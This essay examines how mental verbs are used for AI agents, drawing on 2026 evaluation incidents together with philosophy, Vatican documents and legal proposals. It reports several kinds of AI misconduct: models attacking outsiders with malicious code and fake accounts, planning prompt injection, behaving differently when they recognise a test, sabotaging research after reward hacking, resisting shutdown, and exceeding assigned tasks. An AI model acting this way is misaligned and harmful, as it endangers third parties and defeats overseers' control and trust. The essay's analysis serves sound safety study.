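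Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, most of them several times. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

The two zero attack rates may have different causes. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or against the rules, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles. If those were the real reasons, an easier target would make little difference to Opus 5.5 but might lead GPT-5.5 to attack, even though a table of attack rates would show the two models as equally safe.

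Newer Claude models attacked much less, but they also recognised more often that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned being tested in only 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says the two organisations disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the training.

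GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite difficulty. In 89% of its runs, it correctly wrote that the results it was receiving were fabricated. It might behave better with real people. But Mythos 5 mistakenly wrote much the same about a real person, so a model's claim that nothing is real isn't enough to excuse what it does next. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

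### What "decided" adds

AISI wrote in its incident report that Mythos 5 "decided" to attempt the attack (the programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage). The news site The Record went a little further, writing that the model "decided on its own".

If "decided" means only that the model could have taken several routes and took this one, the word is harmless but adds nothing to the record of its actions. "On its own" adds one true fact, that nobody told the model to attack the maintainer. But a reader could easily take it to mean that the goal was also the model's own, when AISI had set it. AISI also said that its choices in designing the test had, to some degree, made the behaviour possible.

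In Aquinas's sense, a decision is the conclusion of someone reasoning about what to do. Calling something a decision in this sense adds a good deal, because we expect a conclusion to depend on its premises. If a man decides to burn down a shed because he thinks it is empty, telling him that someone is asleep inside should stop him. Järviniemi and colleagues gave Mythos 5 the equivalent of that warning sixteen times. It could draw the right conclusion when they asked, but it carried on with the attack. So the judgment it gave when asked wasn't governing what it did during the task.

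People do this too. A smoker can sincerely say that cigarettes are killing him while he lights another, and we still think he can make decisions. The comparison is imperfect because the smoker holds the belief as he lights the cigarette, while the answers from Mythos 5 came from separate continuations of the same text. In the runs where it attacked, it may never have produced the judgment. The models that attacked wrote something explicit about harm to real people in 11% to 57% of their attacking runs, depending on the model.

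The gap also depends on which question the model is asked. When the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models they compared often attacked despite answering yes. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anyone reporting what a model "believed" when it "decided" therefore has to say which question the model was answering.

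The experiments partly support what we would expect if the model "decided" to attack, and partly contradict it. Its choice of action responded fairly well to a direct order but poorly to facts about harm. A plainer description is that the model attacked an outsider to complete its task after other routes had failed, and that evidence that the outsider was real didn't stop it. This is more worrying than "it decided", and more useful to someone trying to prevent another attack.

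Anthropic's charge of dishonesty is easier to support. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company found severe overreach and dishonesty in the model's use of fake identities. The agent ran several accounts, which gave a false impression of how many people were asking, and it used that impression to get the code accepted. We can establish both facts from the record without settling whether the model thought the maintainer was real.

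### The warning from ape language

In the 1970s, psychologists taught chimpanzees to use signs and announced that the animals had learned something like language. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and admirers thought she had invented a name for it. Then Herbert Terrace, who had raised and taught a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed films of Nim signing and found that the teachers had prompted much of it, with Nim repeating or following from what they had just signed.

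In a 2025 paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare the ape research with research on AI "scheming", which means secretly pursuing goals that developers didn't intend. They argue that the scheming research relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory of what scheming is, and describes its results in mental terms that the evidence doesn't justify. The ape researchers made the same mistakes, and their field lost much of its credibility.

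The criticism fits Hinton's lecture very well, because he lacked a control in which the same model got the same email without the order to pursue renewable energy at all costs.

It fits the study of an actual attack less well. A single malicious submission to a stranger's project shows that a model can make one, whereas a single clip of Washoe can't show that chimpanzees have language, because language is a general ability and one success may be luck. The Palisade researcher who agreed about the task-completion drive said similarly of the shutdown trials that "existence proofs are useful" even though they don't explain a model's behaviour. An anecdote also doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs.

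Researchers at Anthropic say a single alarming transcript should change one's view of the risk in ordinary use only if a similar situation is likely to arise there and the model behaves in the test as it would outside it. The situation in the Apollo email is unlikely to arise in ordinary use, since few companies leave a worker a note explaining how to avoid dismissal. The situation in the July attack is more likely, because developers now routinely give agents long tasks with internet access, although they would normally leave the safeguards on.

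Experimenters have also begun to supply what Summerfield and colleagues asked for. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda removed the conflict between instructions, the resistance went away. Järviniemi and colleagues varied the evidence in steps and repeated each step 25 times. Their phrase "motivated reasoning" still needs scrutiny. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also uses it, and names motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions as the two faults behind the incidents. "Willingness" could describe the attack or explain it, but it can explain the attack only if there is evidence for the willingness besides the attack itself.

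### How far trained dispositions carry over

If a tendency comes from training, the next question is how widely it applies. Mythos 5 was trained to avoid harm, and that training apparently worked when someone asked it a direct question. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't confirm this without details of the training.

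In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Jon Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic used older Claude models to compare ways of training a model to behave well in situations unlike those in its training. One method was to train a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut its misbehaviour to about zero on a test that placed the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped.

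Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the model's score on the test but didn't improve its behaviour in separate audits. As with the robot and the green door, two different goals, "behave well" and "behave well in this sort of story", get the same score in training.

Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, was less encouraging, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues showed that some methods carry over in some tests, while Lindsey describes what often happens. Together they are evidence against assuming that a model has the same character in every context. Everitt and colleagues did find that models ranked similarly across several tasks, but all of those tasks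 involved stacking blocks.

A bad tendency is less worrying if it appears only in a narrow set of situations. If a model resists shutdown only when it is halfway through a set of maths problems, the developer has a small fault to repair. Narrowness is a problem, though, in the restraints that developers rely on. A model that refuses to help a user attack a stranger may have learned to refuse requests, and may not hold back when the attack is a step in a task and nobody has asked for it. It is safer to describe a trained disposition by the situations in which someone has tested it, so that "it avoids harming people" becomes "it said that harming people was wrong when asked, and harmed them anyway in a long hacking task".

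### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) appeared the same day. It concerns the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. In simulations, that model attacked outsiders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI's decision was about a different model, but the similar names make it easy to mistake AISI's results for the reason behind it.

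OpenAI reportedly based its decision on how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved in tests, and didn't first have to establish whether the model wanted to deceive anyone. If a model strays outside its authorised tasks more often than the developer's standard allows, that is reason enough to hold it back, whatever the cause. To fix the model, however, developers need to know why it strays. If the straying depends on unclear instructions, as the shutdown resistance largely did, better wording may fix it. If training rewarded finishing the task at the expense of the rules, developers have to change the training and then check that the improvement extends to cases unlike the ones they trained on.

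They also have to check whether the new model has learned to recognise the test. Breaking the rules in a test shows that a model can break them, but a model that follows them may be well behaved or may behave well only when it notices it is being tested. AISI couldn't tell which was true of the newest Claude models. When OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, its test results needed more interpretation than the failures that had stopped GPT-6.1.

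## What the choice of word settles about blame, moral status and public speech

OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra without deciding whether the model wanted to deceive anyone. That question may be harder to avoid for a court deciding who must pay for damage an agent caused, or for anyone asking whether switching an agent off could wrong it. Journalists have to choose a verb whenever they describe what an agent did.

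### Who answers for a machine's choice

Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that AI is a tool, but an unusual one (Francis 2024, *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*). A knife is under its user's control, but people can design an AI system to "make choices independent of the person" to reach the intended goal. He called these technical choices, because the machine picks among several possibilities by fixed criteria or statistical inference. Human beings also choose, he said, but "in their hearts are capable of deciding". A decision in his sense requires practical evaluation, and he linked it to *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom. Aquinas used the words differently and denied choice even to animals, but he too thought that judging what to do belongs to people.

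Francis concluded that people must never leave decisions to machines. Taken literally, the rule is puzzling, because nobody can hand a decision to a machine that can't decide. His example was a program that some judges consult before granting home confinement. It uses information such as the type of offence, ethnic origin and credit rating to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. Francis warned that judges may in effect let the program determine the outcome. If a judge simply follows the score, nobody has made a decision in Francis's sense, even though the prisoner stays in prison. The rule therefore requires a person to do the evaluating. An inspector could check this by looking at how often and why a judge departs from the score.

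The Holy See's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on AI, quotes Francis's distinction and applies it to blame. According to the note, people who use AI for a task and follow its results remain "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated", and only a human being is truly a moral agent. An earlier paragraph departs from Francis's vocabulary by describing AI as "performing tasks, achieving goals, or making decisions", but this matters little because the argument about responsibility doesn't depend on which verb is used for the machine.

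The Holy See's note also says that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". That is false of the robot that learned to head right when its developers wanted it to find the green door. But the argument about blame doesn't need this claim. In many countries a dog's owner has to pay when it bites a postman, even if the dog wanted to bite him and the owner didn't want it to. A developer can likewise answer for a tendency that nobody assigned, because the developer chose the training and released the system. The note later warns that people may lose some of their control as AI systems learn more independently, which is easier to understand if humans didn't assign all of the systems' goals.

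Francis's successor, Leo XIV (2026), addressed the subject on 30 October 2026 at a meeting of AI scientists in the Vatican. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, he said that machines are tools, not persons, and that giving them rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. He added that this would leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity" (English version in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*). He also quoted his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), which says that AI systems have no experience and no body, do not go through joy and pain, and do not know from the inside what love, work or responsibility means.

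That passage doesn't establish the warning about responsibility, because the law lets a limited company own property and be sued even though it has no body and feels no joy. The better reason for the warning is that developers and users could use a machine's legal personhood to avoid responsibility, and they could do so just as easily if the machine felt pain.

### Penalties for agents

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), two law professors and a philosopher, propose roughly what Leo warned against. In *How to Count AIs*, they imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an agent speed up the home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults AIs from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The householder barely knew what was happening, some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody can identify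 the one that authorised the connection.

Arbel and colleagues want the law to trace each action by an AI agent to a person who could have controlled it, but they don't think this is enough, because no human reviews most of what an agent does during a long task. They argue that AIs already "make independent decisions and have independent goals", which come from a mixture of training, prompts and stored memories that nobody fully controls. So they also want penalties that fall on the agents themselves. They reason that a competent agent will avoid actions that would bring a penalty if the penalty would make its goal harder to reach. They call this logic "purely pragmatic" and say that it doesn't depend on AIs being conscious or sentient.

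A penalty has to fall on the right agent, which is difficult when agents copy themselves, merge and disappear. The proposed solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. An AI would need a secure digital certificate to act for the A-corp, so its actions could be traced to the owners. The AIs in charge would have a strong reason to share the certificate only with AIs that pursue the same goals, since others could use the A-corp's money and computing power for something else. A-corps that shared it carelessly would eventually run out of these resources.

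Other lawyers would rather focus on people than on the machine. Arbel and colleagues cite Jack Balkin, who holds that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings, and Ryan Calo, who wrote in 2015 that "little is gained, and much is arguably lost" by pretending that robots have anything like intent. Calo was writing about the robots of the time, but the concern that this pretence shifts attention from people is much like Leo's.

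The A-corp partly meets that concern, because it must have identifiable human owners, who could be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. If they couldn't have, the injured person would have a claim only on the A-corp's own assets, and an A-corp with none would be very like Leo's faceless entity.

The proposal also depends on penalties changing what agents do. An agent whose task ends at midnight may have no reason to avoid a fine that arrives next month. A model can also fail to act on relevant information in its text. Mythos 5 continued its attack despite sixteen statements that its target was real, and the threat of a fine might have no more effect. Arbel and colleagues expect competition to help, since A-corps that keep incurring damages will lose their resources and "die".

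A-corps are a legal device for controlling agents' goals, but they might also strengthen agents' tendency towards self-preservation. Eric Drexler did not expect AI systems to protect themselves as animals do, because whole systems don't have to survive in order to leave copies. A-corps would have to survive, and competition among them could favour those that protect themselves most effectively.

### Whether the wanting is felt

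A being has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake. Suppose an operator stops an AI agent halfway through a task. The operator has only the unfinished work to consider if the agent feels nothing, but if being stopped hurts, the operator has caused some harm and needs a good enough reason, as a vet does for giving a painful injection. Arbel and colleagues keep this question separate from their own, and say in a note that morally relevant features would be an additional reason to treat AIs as legal persons.

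No measure of goal-directedness can show whether stopping an agent hurts it, because two systems that act alike get the same score even if only one of them feels anything. Alston's functional definition of a want also leaves out feeling, and functionalists and their critics dispute whether any list of causes and effects could capture feeling.

When a dog limps and guards its paw, its behaviour is good evidence of pain. Dogs have nerves like ours and share our ancestry, so we have reason to think that similar behaviour has a similar cause. A language model learned from text that includes writing by people in pain, so it might write "this hurts" whether or not it is in pain. Developers can also train it to write that nothing hurts, so neither statement is strong evidence of whether it feels pain.

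For the same reason, a model's behaviour can't establish the encyclical's claim that AI systems have no joy or pain. In *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican grounds a person's worth in being created in the image of God rather than in behaviour, and says that an unborn child or an unconscious person has this worth whatever they can do. By that standard, a machine couldn't gain the same dignity by performing better. The position is consistent, and it protects people who can do very little. Someone who doesn't share the theology needs another reason to deny that machines have moral status, such as Ezequiel Di Paolo's theory that only something organised like a living body has anything at stake.

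Some philosophers doubt that feeling is what matters. According to the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, a person's life goes better if they get what they want, even if they never find out. For example, a novelist who wants readers gets what she wants even if her book finds them only after her death. If unfelt wants can count, an agent that meets Alston's definition might have interests without having feelings. An opponent can reply that the novelist was once able to feel, and that nothing can go well or badly for something that never could. The two sides may agree about everything the agent does, so observing it further won't settle their disagreement.

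Even if an AI system felt its wants, that wouldn't settle what people may do about them. A patient delirious with fever may desperately want to leave the hospital, and the nurses can take that distress seriously while keeping the door locked.

### Mental verbs in the news

The Holy See complains that people who work on AI tend to describe it in human terms, which "blurs the line between human and machine". It is particularly concerned that children might learn to treat other people as they would a chatbot and see teachers as "mere dispensers of information". Pope Francis thought that people forget AI is not another human being partly because they deeply need companionship. If so, a lonely reader may take "the chatbot cares about you" more literally than the journalist who wrote it intended.

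Mental verbs can also excuse the people who built or tested a system. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* appeared in August 2026, after several tests had gone wrong. "Went rogue" suggests that the agents broke away from people who had done their part. But the article quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who objected that people were lumping together different failures. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected earlier tests to the internet, and AISI had deliberately switched on internet access. Martin thought the common problem was a lack of monitoring, which is a human failure.

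IBTimes UK's headline *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, which also accuses the AI of "Hiding Dangerous Intent", similarly suggests that the goal had been there all along and that somebody uncovered it. According to the article, Anthropic's researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on its training tasks, and when it learned to cheat, other bad behaviour appeared, including sabotage of safety research. A fairer headline would be "Researchers told an AI how to cheat, and it went on to sabotage their work". This still describes the AI in human terms, but it includes the researchers' part.

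Mental verbs are useful because they are short and often predict behavior well. Willison quotes AISI's statement that Mythos 5 "planned a prompt injection to compromise other coding agents". A prompt injection is text that an attacker places where another AI will read it as an instruction. There was no completed action to report, but the maintainers of other projects would have wanted to know about the plan. They could infer from "planned" what the agent was likely to do next. If AISI had written that "the output contained a description of a prompt injection", they might have taken the output for an essay on computer security.

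Mental verbs can also help researchers form a question. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI wasn't yet sure when the agent "understood" that its actions were real, or how far it "believed" it was in a fictional test. Those words led naturally to an experiment, which was to give the model more evidence that the target was real and see whether it stopped.

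Avoiding mental verbs can also hide a danger. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models' invalid justifications for their actions could make monitoring harder. A supervisor who reads in an agent's notes that its target is simulated may let it carry on. It is hard to warn anyone about this without a word such as "justification" or "excuse". Mechanical language has misleading metaphors too. Scientific American describes failures that let an evaluation "spill into the real world", which suggests an accident, although AISI had switched on the internet access on purpose and the model had attacked a stranger.

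Developers also use mental language to shape a model's values. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes values that Claude should have and explains why it should act in certain ways. Anthropic uses the document in training to produce those values, but acknowledges in it that current models may have flawed ones. Readers therefore can't treat these descriptions as findings about Claude, and need tests to tell whether the training worked.

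Anthropic called Mythos 5's use of fake identities in July "a severe form of dishonesty". The record supports that charge, but dishonesty is also a fault of character, and we normally blame whoever has it. Readers may therefore see Anthropic as an employer let down by a dishonest employee, rather than ask who made and checked the model, as they would if a shop's scales were dishonest. Writing "the model we trained was severely dishonest" would have made the company's part harder to forget, though the original phrase isn't evasive, since a company gains little by calling its own product dishonest.

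### Three sentences rewritten

A writer can keep a mental word by saying what it covers and what the reader should expect. The full headline in Scientific American is "AI agents went rogue again—this time with a heap of deception". For the worst of the AISI runs, a headline and the line beneath it could read:

> **AI agent used fake accounts to push malicious code in UK test**
> The agent had internet access and was trying to finish a hacking task that its testers had set. "Trying" here refers to the agent's behavior, not to any feelings. Similar agents may attack outsiders when other methods fail, especially if nobody has told them not to.

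Saying that the agent was "trying" means only that it kept redirecting its actions towards the outcome, and this account again includes the testers. The prediction comes from AISI's later experiments, in which an explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks.

The second sentence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. As the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes it, reckless and deceptive behaviours "do not appear to be completely absent" from the final model. A reckless driver knows about a danger and doesn't care. But according to hugobowne, in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic uses "reckless" only as shorthand for ignoring safety limits that someone has stated or that common sense would supply. A clearer version would be:

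> We call the model "reckless" when it ignores safety limits, whatever the cause, and "deceptive" when it hides what it has done. The final model may still do both. It will probably sometimes go further than you asked, so we recommend checking its account of its work against the logs.

The Institute for Security and Technology gives an example of the model going too far. When someone asked the model to end one evaluation job, it also shut down others. The rewritten version still needs a frequency, because "sometimes" could mean one task in twenty or one in a million, and a company deciding whether to let the model manage its servers needs to know which.

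Sceptics often say something like "It doesn't want anything, it's just predicting the next word." This denies a mental state and hints at a prediction without making one. A sceptic who was thinking of the shutdown experiments could say instead:

> These models feel no urge to stay switched on. If their instructions clearly put shutdown first, they won't try to prevent it, just as o3 and o4-mini never did in 500 test runs.

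The first sentence uses "urge" to mean a feeling, so test runs cannot confirm or refute it. The second describes behaviour in one kind of situation, and a single run in which either model disabled the switch would refute it.
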